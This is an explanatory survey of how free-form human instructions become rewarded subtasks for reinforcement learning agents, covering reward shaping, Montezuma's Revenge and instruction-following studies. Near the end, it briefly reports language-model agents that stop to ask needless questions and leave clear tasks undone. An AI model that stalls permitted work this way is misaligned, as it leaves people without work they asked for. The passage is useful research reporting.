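# Turning free-form human descriptions into rewarded subtasks for reinforcement learning agents

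## What a rewarded subtask is and how it was first built by hand

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. Agents trained this way play board and video games and control robots, but they learn slowly, or not at all, when the only reward comes at the end of a long task. One remedy is to reward the steps along the way too. Someone then has to name the steps, write code that recognises when each is done, and repeat that work for every new task.

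Anyone can describe the steps of a task in a sentence, but early systems that used language to name steps accepted only a short list of fixed phrases, and each phrase relied on hand-written code to check whether it was true yet. Removing both restrictions, so that a person can write freely and the agent is still rewarded correctly for the steps described, means solving several separate problems, which are easiest to see in a system that avoided them.

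### Agents, states and sparse reward

At every time step the environment, which may be a game or the room around a robot, is in some state. The agent chooses an action, and the environment produces a new state and a reward. The agent's policy gives, for each state, the probability of each action. Learning means changing the policy until the rewards add up to as much as possible. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, write this sum, the return from time t, as

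G(t) = R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward that lies a hundred steps further off counts for about 37 per cent of its face value. The agent often lacks the full state and has only an observation of it, such as the picture on an Atari screen.

A reward is sparse when it is zero in almost every state. Sparse rewards are easy to write. Waytowich, Barton and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Narration-based Reward Shaping Approach using Grounded Natural Language Commands* that a designer working with the strategy game StarCraft II can give a positive reward for a win and zero for everything else, without ever having to think about what a good position looks like. But sparse rewards are hard to learn from, because zeros typically leave the policy unchanged, so the agent may go on acting at random for a very long time before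 it happens to win.

Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a maze of underground rooms, became the standard hard case. In the first room, the player has to use ladders and a rope to reach a key. The player earns no points before reaching the key, and dies after stepping off a platform or touching the skull on the floor. Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa (2017), in *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*, trained Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic (A3C), a strong learning algorithm of the time, on the game for 72 hours and more than 200 million frames. It consistently scored 0, and the trained agent tended to die almost at once.

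### The parts of a subtask

Hierarchical reinforcement learning, which studies agents that act on several time scales, formally represents a step of a longer task as an option. Klissarov and colleagues define an option by the states where it may start, the policy the agent follows while it lasts, and a function that gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends there. Many methods add an option reward, separate from the environment's own. Each option also has an identifier, which can be a number, a vector or a sentence. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to grasp an object. The option may start when the object is near, and it ends with a reward when the robot holds the object.

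Leave the policy for the agent to learn, and what remains for the person who sets the task is a rewarded subtask. It has five parts:

- a description, such as "climb down the ladder"
- a start, the condition under which this subtask becomes the current one
- a completion test, which settles at each moment whether the subtask is done
- a reward, for completion or for progress towards it
- a hand-over, the rule for what comes next

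The start condition is often trivial, since many systems let an option begin anywhere, and in a fixed list each subtask begins where the last one ended. The completion test matters far more, because it determines both the reward and when the agent moves to the next subtask. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one construction in which the reward is the similarity between the current state and the goal, and the option ends when that similarity passes a threshold. A test that fires too early rewards the agent for an unfinished subtask and starts the next one in a state where it may make no sense.

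### Paying for progress without paying for circles

Deciding how to reward a subtask is a separate problem. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned a reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

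The standard repair comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give every state a score Φ(s), the potential, and on each move from a state s to a state s′ pay the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Potential-based shaping rewards each move by γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state). Suppose Φ is a progress score between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.99. A move that raises the score from 0.2 to 0.5 gives a reward of 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.295, and the move back gives 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.302. The rewards for the round trip add up to −0.007, so an agent gains nothing by shuttling between the two states.

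If the agent receives a plain bonus equal to each rise and no penalty for falls, each round trip adds 0.3 to its reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, repeating the trip forever is worth 0.3 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 15. If the reward for finishing the task is 1, the agent does better by never finishing.

The formula protects whole policies as well as this one loop, and the reason is a cancellation. Add up the discounted extra rewards along any path from state s₀ to state s_T. The score of every state in between enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the two ends survive:

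γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the score is zero wherever an episode can end, the added rewards total −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did on the way. From a given start, every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the original reward, apart from a simple rescaling, can give a worse policy the highest return, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

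The form of a reward can determine whether an agent learns. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents in small grid mazes, using straight-line distance to the goal to reward them in two different ways. With the potential formula, agents in a maze with a single wall ended with a success rate of 97 per cent. With a bonus for every move closer to the goal, agents learned nothing in any of 20 runs, in that maze or in one with lava, and their final policies went round in loops in almost every episode.

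The theorem does not guarantee faster learning, though. Müller and Kudenko (2025) stress in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that speed depends on the potential. In the lava maze, Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that a potential based on the shortest safe path raised final success from 76 to 93 per cent, while one based on straight-line distance brought no clear gain. With straight-line distance, 53 per cent of episodes early in training ended in the lava, against 23 per cent without shaping. Their potentials were negative distances, and the potential has to be zero when an episode ends, so falling into the lava counted as a rise. A potential that measures progress from 0 to 1 has the opposite problem. The shaping subtracts the whole potential at the last step, even when that step completes the task, so the task's own reward has to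 outweigh the loss.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) also limits the classical guarantee to potentials that do not change over time. A score from a model that is still learning therefore needs a separate argument.

The scheme can accommodate subtasks if the potential depends on how many are done. Klassen describes an example from the 1999 paper in which an agent on a grid has to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential is −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of subgoals done and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. Each flag raises the potential by t/5. The state therefore has to record which flags the agent already has. Later work made this record explicit in reward machines, which are finite automata whose states record which steps are done.

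### Eighteen commands for Montezuma's Revenge

Kaplan and colleagues, a Stanford team who describe themselves as new to reinforcement learning, started with an easier game, Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. They wrote code that finds the ball and paddle by template matching, which means comparing patches of the screen with stored pictures. Even this was fiddly, because the paddle shrinks as the game goes on and the ball changes colour with its height. The agent earned extra reward whenever the paddle was under the ball, and lost some reward each time it lost a life.

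After 12,000 training iterations, the agent with the extra reward scored more than three times as high as plain A3C. By 36,000 iterations it had lost that advantage, and by 100,000 it was behind. The team thought this was partly because staying under the ball stops being a good strategy once the ball moves faster than the paddle. Breakout also rewards the agent for every brick it breaks, so there was little reward sparsity to fix.

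For Montezuma's Revenge, they wrote a new template matcher and chose 18 commands, including "Climb up the ladder", "Jump to the rope", "Get the key" and "Go to the left side of the room". Before adding any language, they ran a pilot that rewarded the agent for reaching hand-picked locations. The agent consistently left the first room and had a mean score of 400, so rewarded steps worked even without language.

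To build a dataset pairing language commands with game frames, the team played through the game several times, saved the frames, and used the template matcher to list which of the 18 commands each short run of frames satisfied. This gave 15,000 frames for training, plus 3,000 from a separate playthrough for validation.

They trained a network with two branches on these labels. One branch turns a pair of consecutive frames, which together show motion, into ten numbers. The other turns the words of a command, read in order, into another ten. To test for completion, the network multiplies the two sets of numbers position by position and adds up the products. A positive sum means that the frames satisfy the command. On Breakout, a version that ignored word order did barely better than guessing, because "The ball is to the right of the paddle" has the same words as "The paddle is to the right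 of the ball."

For the last stage, reinforcement learning, the team wrote out the route through the game as an ordered list of commands, 21 of them for the first room alone. The agent receives recent frames, the current command, and the ten-number codes for both, so its policy can depend on which command is in force. At each step, the trained network compares the latest pair of frames with the current command. If the result is positive, the agent gets a small bonus on top of the game score and moves to the next command.

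This bonus is not a difference of potentials, so the 1999 theorem does not cover it. The hand-over from one instruction to the next prevents farming. Once the agent has been rewarded for "Climb down the ladder", it cannot climb back up and earn the same bonus again. However, the policy that collects the most bonus and score combined is not guaranteed to be the best at the game.

After 10 million frames the agent scored 500. A3C's published score at that point was 0.1, and the best of the other algorithms in the comparison scored 76.4. After 60 million frames the agent reached 3,500, against 2,500 for the top entry on the public leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard test environments. The team mention one higher score, 6,600 after 100 million frames, from an agent that used an added reward for exploration and no language.

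They also warn that their tables "do not represent an apples-to-apples comparison", since their agent receives a helpful instruction along with the frames and the others do not. They defend this by saying that such help is the whole point, and that an agent could expect this kind of help in the real world. The first argument is fair, but the second is harder to accept, because the list is a complete route written by people who knew the solution and which 18 phrases would work. The pilot with hand-picked locations suggests that a good part of the gain came from the route.

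### Two kinds of template

"Template" can mean two different things in a system like this. The first is a sentence template, a fixed phrase or a phrase with slots, to which every instruction must conform. The 18 commands are sentence templates without slots. Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019) found in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* that most work joining language to reinforcement learning used synthetic language, often from simple templates, because it is easy to produce and keeps the problem small. The second is a detection rule, hand-written code that decides whether a phrase is true of the current game or robot state. In the Montezuma agent, this is the template matcher, which works on pictures, not sentences.

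A designer can relax either one and keep the other. That makes claims of "natural language" guidance easy to misread.

Although the rules already gave the answer, Kaplan and colleagues trained a network because they hoped it would apply the meaning of a command to situations outside its training data. To test this, they removed every frame of the second room from the training set but kept that room in the validation set. The error did not go up. It was 0.0020 with all rooms and 0.0013 without the second. The table lists these numbers as percentages, but even if they are fractions, the network disagreed with its labels only about once in five hundred judgements.

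The template matcher produced those labels, so the error measures how well the network copies the matcher's detection rules. If a rule is wrong about what "Go to the center of the room" means, a network with zero error makes the same mistake. Every frame also came from a person playing through the game. An agent early in training spends its time in other places, such as halfway off a platform or next to the skull, and the validation error doesn't measure how often the network mistakenly gives reward there.

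Waytowich and colleagues applied the same design to StarCraft II, where its dependence on rules is easier to see. The agent had to build as many marines (soldiers) as possible, and the researchers used five commands, including "build a supply depot". A rule counted that command as fulfilled when the number of screen pixels belonging to supply depots rose. This time the game states came from an agent acting at random, which gave a messier sample than human play. The network matched the rule-made labels on 80.4 per cent of test cases.

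They then trained a second agent that took its bonuses straight from the rules, with no network and no language. It learned faster at first, with 30 to 35 marines a game against 25 to 30 for the agent with commands. The agent with commands overtook it only after about 70 million of the 90 million training steps. An agent with no extra reward ended at about 5 marines a game. The late lead of the agent with commands is hard to interpret because it also received the network's codes as inputs, and the rule-based agent had no equivalent input.

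The same study tried new wordings, replacing "build" with "construct", "select" with "choose", and "train" with "prepare". The agent still learned, and reached roughly 25 to 30 marines. So a network can handle small changes to a sentence template, though it performs somewhat worse. But each new command differs from the old one by only a word or two and still describes exactly one step, for which somebody had already written a detection rule. The study acknowledges that such rules are not possible for every task, and suggests that people could instead play or watch the game and mark the moments when a command is fulfilled. Later work did this and trained on human annotations.

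### One sentence in place of nine commands

In the Montezuma list, the agent needs nine commands to reach the key. They take it down a ladder, to the rope, to the right side of the room, down another ladder, to the bottom, to the centre, to the left side, up a ladder and to the key. A person looking at the same screen might write, "Get the key, but watch out for the skull."

Only the first three words match a permitted command, the ninth in the list. The eight before it are missing, and the writer probably never thought of them as steps. The rest of the sentence matches no command. None of the commands mentions the skull, so the network could not have learned to link that word to anything on the screen. The warning also doesn't describe something the agent can finish. If it were added to the list with a test for whether the agent is clear of the skull, the agent would earn the reward in the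 first frame, when it is standing at the top of the room and has done nothing.

Another person might write a longer description, like the example instruction for this game in Luketina and colleagues' survey: go down the ladder, be careful not to fall off a conveyor belt, then continue to a yellow rope and the platform beyond it. This is closer to the hand-made list, but it still mixes moves with a hazard and identifies objects by colour.

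Any replacement for the 18 commands and the template matcher has to do the work that the Stanford team did by hand. It has to ground the sentence, which means linking "the key" and "the skull" to particular things in this room and settling which ladder comes first. It has to supply the steps that the sentence leaves out, in an order that works and close enough together for an untrained agent to reach each one by chance. Every step needs a completion test that works in the states such an agent actually reaches. "Watch out for the skull" has to become a condition that applies the whole way to the key. The system also has to track which steps are done and set rewards that the agent can't collect repeatedly without making progress.

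The last job is checking that rewards are given correctly. The template matcher supplied the correct answers for the Montezuma network, so its makers could report an error rate. Without the detection rules, those answers are no longer available. If the agent then receives the reward for getting the key when it doesn't have the key, neither the bonus nor the rising total will reveal this false reward, and someone has to find another way to detect it.

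## What people write when no format is prescribed

Kaplan and colleagues could fit their 18 commands to what their template matcher detects, but people who write freely don't know what the code can detect. They write for a reader who can see the same screen and knows what a ladder or a skull is, and they leave out whatever that reader could work out.

### How free descriptions differ from templates

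The most visible difference is wording. Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020) had people type requests about objects in a simulated room for *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*. One person typed "Keep the cup in atub" where the template was "Put a mug on the tray". Another wrote "place the rail on tthe bed" for "Put a train on the bed".

People also omit steps, such as the eight that come before "Get the key". A single description can mix levels of detail. For example, the conveyor-belt instruction from Luketina and colleagues gives the timing of one move (walk right "immediately") but ends well before the agent reaches the key.

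*The Human-VLA Communication Gap* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes several other kinds of phrasing. "The bin on the left" refers to an object that the listener can identify only by seeing the scene. "The banana should be in the bowl" gives an outcome but no action. "I need room on this table" gives only a wish, so the listener has to decide what to move and where. "Put all the fruit in the bowl" covers several steps, and the number of steps depends on how much fruit there is.

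Luketina and colleagues distinguish goals from constraints, such as "avoid the scorpion", and from general facts, such as "scorpions are fast". A free-form description can contain all three, but only a goal can directly become a rewarded subtask. "Watch out for the skull", for example, is a prohibition and would have to be converted first.

These problems also need different fixes. A system has to know the language to handle synonyms, observe the scene to interpret "the bin on the left", and know how the environment works to supply a missing step. Researchers made progress on synonyms first.

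### Trained on templates, tested on people

Luketina and colleagues found in 2019 that most work used synthetic language. They noted that human-written instructions had not become standard because reinforcement learning needs too much data. A simulator can generate a new template instruction for every episode, but people can't write instructions that fast. Some groups still collected human text, including descriptions of play in Montezuma's Revenge for *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

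Hill and colleagues worked around the shortage by training agents entirely on template instructions and using human sentences only for the test. In one task, "Find a X", the agent had to lift the correct one of two objects, and the task used 80 object names in all. In the other, "Put a X on the Y", it had to put one of three movable objects on a bed or a tray.

The researchers used BERT, a network already trained on large amounts of text, to help the agent apply what it had learned to new words. BERT turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. Words that people use in similar ways get similar numbers, so a policy that has learned to respond to "mug" will respond in much the same way to "cup". They kept BERT's weights fixed because further training on a few template sentences would have fitted it to those sentences alone.

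For the test, 40 annotators each entered a room with a single object and wrote down what they found. For the putting task, people saw a red object and a white object and had to ask somebody to put the red one on the white one without mentioning colour. Their instructions contained 180 different words, compared with 19 in the templates. For the finding task, people used 557 different words, compared with 82 in the templates.

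In the putting task, where chance was 17 per cent, an agent that learned its words from scratch succeeded on 99 per cent of template instructions but only 36 per cent of human ones. When both nouns were replaced with synonyms ("Put a locomotive on the bunk"), it succeeded on 3 per cent. The best agent with BERT succeeded on 98 per cent of template instructions, 70 per cent of those with two synonyms and 70 per cent of human ones. In the finding task, where chance was 50 per cent, BERT raised success on human instructions from 61 to 76 per cent.

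Synonyms account for only part of that gain, because spelling was also a large part of the difficulty. The best putting agent had also trained with artificial typos, which replaced each character with a neighbouring key one time in a hundred. The simplest BERT agent, trained without typos, scored 49 per cent on human instructions. An agent that had no pretrained weights, but split words into the same small pieces as BERT and trained with typos, scored 56 per cent.

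Hill and colleagues argue that their best agents were near the highest achievable score, because people new to the task scored 69 per cent on putting and 75 per cent on finding. This estimate is rough, since it comes from five testers and twenty episodes, but they explain the limit convincingly by noting that nobody can reliably obey "Put a toy on the bed" when every object in the room could be a toy.

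The test no longer used sentence templates, but it still relied on detection rules. The researchers wrote a reward function for each spatial relation to check in the simulator whether the right object was resting in the right place. They also designed a training curriculum specifically for the putting task. Every human sentence described one task that the agent had already practised, so no missing steps had to be supplied. A text encoder can place "grab the key" close to "Get the key", but neither phrase mentions a ladder or a rope, and a better encoding of the words doesn't produce the eight completion tests for the steps in between.

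### What fifty people wrote after watching a robot

Xu and Wu studied what people state and what they leave to the listener. They made videos of a simulated robot completing 15 tabletop tasks, from putting a banana in a bowl to sorting food by colour. Fifty students with no experience of robotics watched the videos without seeing the tasks' names. Xu and Wu asked them first what the robot's user had wanted to accomplish, and then how they would ask another person to do the same thing. This gave 750 instructions.

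The researchers chose a human listener because people might write more literally for a robot. The instructions are therefore natural, but someone training a game agent knows the reader is a machine and may spell out more. The opening question about what the user wanted may also have led participants to describe goals more than steps.

Xu and Wu sorted the instructions by three factors:

- task content: an action ("put the mug in the bin"), an outcome ("the mug should be in the bin") or an intent ("I want to clear the table")
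- reference form: a direct name, a description that depends on the scene, or no reference at all
- composition: one clause for each manipulation, several objects grouped under one verb, or a collective phrase such as "all the yellow objects"

Two language models proposed the labels, and a label counted only if two people agreed on it. The scheme covered 96.7 per cent of the instructions. Most of the others were phrases like "do the same with the rest". The scheme has no category for prohibitions, but participants had little reason to write any because the videos showed successful runs with nothing to avoid.

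### Three ratios for what an instruction contains

To put numbers on the omissions, Xu and Wu break each task into K events. An event has three components: an action, an object, and a destination or resulting state. Each component gets a 0 if the instruction omits it, a 1 if the instruction expresses it but the listener needs the scene or context to pin it down, and a 2 if the instruction states it directly. J is the number of separate manipulations that the instruction distinguishes. Then

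semantic coverage = (components scored 1 or 2) / 3K

groundedness = (components scored 2) / 3K

decomposition = J / K.

Suppose the task is to put a banana and an apple into a bowl, and someone writes, "The yellow fruit and the apple should be in the bowl." The task has two events and six components. The instruction omits both actions, so coverage is 4/6, or 0.67. It directly names the apple and the bowl, which counts once for each event, but a reader has to look at the table to identify "the yellow fruit," so groundedness is 3/6, or 0.50. One verb covers both events, so decomposition is 1/2.

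Participants wrote more for longer tasks, but not in proportion. Instructions averaged 9.1 words for tasks with one event and 15.8 for tasks with three or more. Over the same range, coverage fell from 0.95 to 0.74, groundedness from 0.89 to 0.27, and decomposition from 1.00 to 0.21, the largest drop.

How much participants shortened their instructions depended on the task. For tasks with no common rule, such as moving a banana and then a Rubik's cube, 63 per cent of the instructions listed every manipulation. Only 12 per cent did so when a rule covered all the events, as in putting all the black objects in a bin. If the task served an obvious purpose, such as clearing up, 55 per cent of participants gave only the purpose.

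"Get the key, but watch out for the skull" counts as one unit because the warning isn't a step. Kaplan and colleagues needed nine commands to reach the key, so the decomposition ratio is 1/9, or about 0.11.

This adapts a measure made for object manipulation. Xu and Wu count a permanent change in an object's state or position as an event, but not the arm movements that cause it. By that standard, only the key changes, and the ratio would be 1. The figure of 0.11 is based on the steps that an untrained agent needs rewards for, so it depends on who listed them. The Stanford team's shorter, illustrative list of seven steps would make it 0.14.

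A low ratio can also have different causes. "Put all the fruit in the bowl" has low decomposition but full coverage, since anyone who can see the fruit can write out the steps. The eight steps are missing from the Montezuma sentence, which includes only three of 27 components even by a generous count.

### What each omission costs

Xu and Wu next tested three robot controllers on all 120 tasks in RoboLab, a simulation benchmark for robot arms. Of these tasks, 64 need one event and 56 need more. Two of the controllers, π0.5 and π0-FAST, are vision-language-action policies, which are trained to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The third, Cosmos3-Edge, also predicts how the scene will look as it acts. Each controller attempted every combination of task and instruction ten times.

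A language model wrote these instructions to fit chosen positions in the scheme, so the researchers could vary one factor at a time. When 20 other people saw a human and a generated instruction side by side, they identified the human one 52.8 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. An inspector judged 96.0 per cent of the generated instructions faithful to the task, but only 90.6 per cent of those for tasks with a purpose such as clearing up. Faulty instructions may therefore explain a little of the loss on those tasks.

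For comparison, each task also had an instruction that named every action, object and destination, with one clause per event. The results for π0.5, the strongest of the three, were as follows.

| What the instruction does | Success | Success with full instruction | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes objects and places in ways that depend on the scene | 35.2% | 38.0% | 2.8 |
| Gives an outcome, no action | 33.5% | 38.0% | 4.5 |
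| Names neither object nor destination | 26.9% | 38.0% | 11.1 |
| Gives only an intent | 22.8% | 38.0% | 15.2 |
| Groups several events under one verb | 15.9% | 23.5% | 7.6 |
| Uses one collective phrase for several events | 13.1% | 23.5% | 10.4 |

The last two rows have a lower baseline because only tasks with several events can have their events combined. Relative to the baseline, collective phrases reduce the policy's performance the most, by 44 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for intents. This comparison is slightly loose because Xu and Wu tested collective phrases on 50 tasks but took the baseline from all 56 tasks with several events.

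The other two controllers showed the same pattern. Xu and Wu estimated the effect of each type of omission separately for each of the three controllers. An event that was not separated out in the instruction lowered performance by 4.4 to 5.2 points, a missing action, object or destination by 3.6 to 4.8, and a reference that depended on the scene by only 1.0 to 1.6. People rely more on folding events together as tasks get longer, and the policies were worst at separating those events.

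The benchmark may understate how much omitting details from an instruction reduces success. When an instruction gave only an intent and mentioned neither object nor destination, the instruction's coverage was zero, yet π0.5 still succeeded 18.8 per cent of the time, probably because many of the scenes offer few sensible things to do. The same omission should reduce success more in a more cluttered room.

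Questions that people had posted for their own purposes show a similar effect outside robotics. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) paired 653 questions about images from Korean online communities with explicit rewrites. It tested vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, and the rewriting alone raised their scores by 8 to 22 points. Letting the models search the web did not make up for the information missing from the original questions.

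### Complete instructions can still fail

Even when instructions left nothing out, π0.5 completed only 23.5 per cent of tasks with several events. Xu and Wu therefore distinguish the information gap, the loss caused by what an instruction leaves unresolved, from an execution gap that remains when the instruction is complete.

The test of the execution gap used the same fully explicit commands in two conditions, giving the controller either all of them at the start or one at a time. Giving them one at a time helped all three controllers, even though it added no information. π0-FAST improved most, from 8.2 to 19.5 per cent. The controllers probably did better because their training data consisted largely of short commands for single events.

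They then moved the arm back to its starting position between commands, leaving the objects where they were. Success rose by a further 11.8 points for π0.5 and 5.8 for Cosmos3-Edge. A controller that can pick up a block can still fail if the previous step left its arm in an unfamiliar position. Agents face the same difficulty each time they move from one rewarded subtask to the next.

Splitting the instruction into commands given one at a time helped, but it also requires rules for when to move on to the next command. Xu and Wu used the benchmark's built-in success conditions, read directly from the simulator, to detect when each event was complete. If an event ran out of time, the next command followed anyway.

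### When to ask the speaker

Some descriptions leave out information that only the speaker can supply. If there are three cups on the counter and someone says "bring the cup", a better view of the counter won't show which one they want.

In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how much asking questions helps an agent that has been given a vague request. Their simulated household robot had to fetch one particular object. It could search the rooms and put yes-or-no questions to a language model that knew the target and played the user. In homes it had not seen before, the trained agent succeeded 89.8 per cent of the time. An agent with the same training but no ability to ask succeeded 33.7 per cent of the time, slightly below the 37.3 per cent achieved by choosing a matching object at random and moving it with a perfect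 planner. When the task required more questions than any in training, the success rates were 65.2 per cent with questions and 22.4 per cent without.

The agent learned to ask because questions earned reward. It received 10 for finishing the task, 2.5 for a completed subgoal and up to 1 in total for useful questions, with small penalties for extra questions and for time. Before training, another language model read the simulator's hidden state and listed the subgoals and useful sequences of questions. Success in the new homes fell to 34.9 per cent when training rewarded subgoals but not questions, and to zero when it used only the reward for finishing and the time penalty.

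The test conditions were favorable. The agent, rather than the user, was now limited to fixed phrases, because its questions had to fit one of three sentence templates, about an object's appearance, place or size. The agent also asked 2.6 times as many questions as it needed, but the user was simulated and couldn't lose patience.

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, work out when a question is worth the interruption. Their robot has dropped an object or failed to find it, and can either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person. Let p be the probability that the diagnosis is right. The correct repair costs 1, a wrong one adds 10, and a question costs 3. The person gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, no useful answer 15 per cent and a wrong answer 5 per cent. The expected costs are

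acting: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p

asking: 3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p.

The two are equal at p ≈ 0.59, and below that the robot should ask. If the penalty for a question is 1, the threshold rises to 0.82. If the penalty is 10, the robot should never ask.

The same calculation works if p is the probability that a system has understood an instruction correctly. In reward design, a mistake usually does more harm than one failed repair, because the agent will train on the wrong reward from start to finish, while the system needs to ask only once. If the penalty for a wrong reading is 100 instead of 10, the system should ask unless it is about 91 per cent sure.

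Knowing p is difficult. Pathak and Krishna tested six open vision-language models and found that the models' stated confidence did not predict whether they were right. The models also asked questions roughly as often when each question cost four times as much. The researchers therefore recommend using accuracy measured beforehand to decide whether to ask.

Other language-model agents often fail to ask for clarification when they need it, and sometimes ask when they don't. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarifying an underspecified goal would raise success by 15.3 points, yet in most of the software set-ups it covers, agents asked for clarification only 8.5 to 10.7 per cent of the time. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found that, on tasks that were already clear, models stopped to ask a needless question and left the work undone in 2.6 to 17.3 per cent of runs.

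The first room of Montezuma's Revenge has one key and one skull, so the system doesn't need to ask which one the user means. It could ask for the route, but then the user would end up dictating the nine commands after all. It would be better to ask about the warning, because "watch out" could mean that the agent must never touch the skull or that it should keep well away from it. The route to the key runs along the floor where the skull is, so a penalty for coming near the skull could teach the agent to stay on the upper platforms and never reach the key.

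## Learning what descriptions mean from annotated behaviour

In the Montezuma agent, hand-written rules determined which frames matched "Get the key". People can also supply these pairings by watching recordings of the game and describing what they see. A model can then learn from the pairs which descriptions fit which behaviour, and its prediction of whether a new pair matches can serve as a reward.

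However, people supply only matching pairs of recordings and descriptions. A model trained on those alone could answer "yes" every time and never be wrong, so the designer also has to make mismatched pairs, usually by attaching someone else's description to a recording. The designer also chooses how long each recording lasts, how many people describe it and which descriptions to throw away, all of which affect what the model can learn.

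### Three-second clips of Montezuma's Revenge

Goyal, Niekum and Mooney collected such data for *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. They cut 20 recordings of people playing Montezuma's Revenge, about 183,000 frames, into 2,708 overlapping three-second clips. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, first watched a minute or two of the game. Each worker then saw six clips and wrote what they would tell a friend to do to play that way. Three people described each clip.

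The researchers read the descriptions, about 8,100 in all, in sets of six. They threw out a whole set if it contained a stock phrase such as "Good game!" or if all six were nearly the same, which left 6,870. They didn't correct spelling or check whether each description matched its clip, so the data include "ladder dwon and running this away" and the single word "wait".

A player makes only a move or two in a three-second clip, so people mostly described moves. Of 20 randomly chosen descriptions printed in the paper, nine mention a ladder, one mentions skulls and none mentions a key. Longer clips would show more outcomes, such as fetching the key, but would make it harder to tell which part of the clip a phrase refers to.

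### Rewarding typical movements

The model, called LEARN (LanguagE-Action Reward Network), represents a stretch of play as an action-frequency vector, which lists the fraction of time steps spent on each of the game's 18 actions. If a player moves left for half of the steps, climbs down for 30 per cent and jumps left for the rest, the vector contains 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and fifteen zeros. The model receives no images of the screen.

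To make a matching pair, the researchers combined the vector from a random stretch of play with the description of that play. For a mismatched pair, they either drew a different description at random or kept the description and generated a random vector. They produced 160,000 pairs from 14 rooms for training and 40,000 from ten other rooms for validation. For each pair, the network outputs the probability p that the vector and description are related.

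During reinforcement learning, the vector f covers all the actions the agent has taken so far. The potential is the difference between the two probabilities,

φ(f) = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

and potential-based shaping turns changes in it into rewards. If p rises from 0.75 to 0.80, the potential rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and with γ = 0.99 the reward is 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.094.

Goyal and colleagues tested this on 15 tasks in which the agent had to get from a fixed starting point to a fixed goal. The agent received a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. Three workers described a sample path for each task, and the agent trained for 500,000 steps with one of those descriptions. Goyal and colleagues did ten training runs per description, and ten per task without language.

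Agents with the language reward completed 1,529 episodes on average, 69 per cent more than the 903 completed by agents without it, although the paper gives the improvement as 60 per cent. The language reward significantly sped up learning on 11 tasks, slowed it on one and made no clear difference on three. The researchers chose the settings for each task using only the other 14, so they didn't tune the method to the task being tested. But every task covered a short, fixed route, and later work found that rewards of this kind failed on the full game.

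To see what the network had learned, the researchers measured how its score correlated with each action during training. For "climb down the ladder", the correlation was slightly positive for moving down (0.07) and between −0.55 and −0.61 for the other common actions, so the reward worked mainly by discouraging those actions. In the one task where language did harm, "Jump once then down", the score correlated at 0.51 with moving left and only 0.07 with jumping on the spot. Goyal and colleagues suspect this is because players usually jump while moving sideways, and people write "jump" for a jump in any direction.

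LEARN can therefore connect "get the key" only with the movements players typically made when someone mentioned a key, perhaps climbing and jumping. The agent earns the same reward for making those movements in an empty corner as next to the key. "Watch out for the skull" can at most encourage jumping or waiting, whether or not a skull is nearby. The vector also discards order, so going left and then down looks the same as going down and then left. The researchers think actions were enough in their tests because most objects in the game can be used in only one way.

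LEARN needs no sentence templates, and its language reward needs no detection rules. But it has no completion test, because its score rates the agent's behaviour so far without establishing that the agent has the key. The environment still checked whether the agent had reached each goal. The researchers suggest handling several instructions in a row by adding a separate module that decides when each one is complete.

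### Learning from finished states

Other designs base the reward on the result of the agent's actions. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, trained a reward model on instructions paired with pictures of the finished state. Their agent moved coloured blocks around a small grid and received a reward of 1 whenever the model estimated a probability above 0.5 that the current picture fulfilled the instruction.

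To create mismatched examples, the training procedure paired each state the agent visited with the instruction it was following and labelled the pair "not done". The model therefore trained on states that an untrained agent reaches by acting clumsily. The Montezuma agent's training frames lacked such states.

These labels become less accurate as the agent improves, because more of its states fulfil the instruction. To reduce the problem, Bahdanau and colleagues ranked the agent's states by the model's score and used only the lowest-scoring quarter as mismatches. When they kept a larger share, training started faster but got worse after 100 to 200 million steps.

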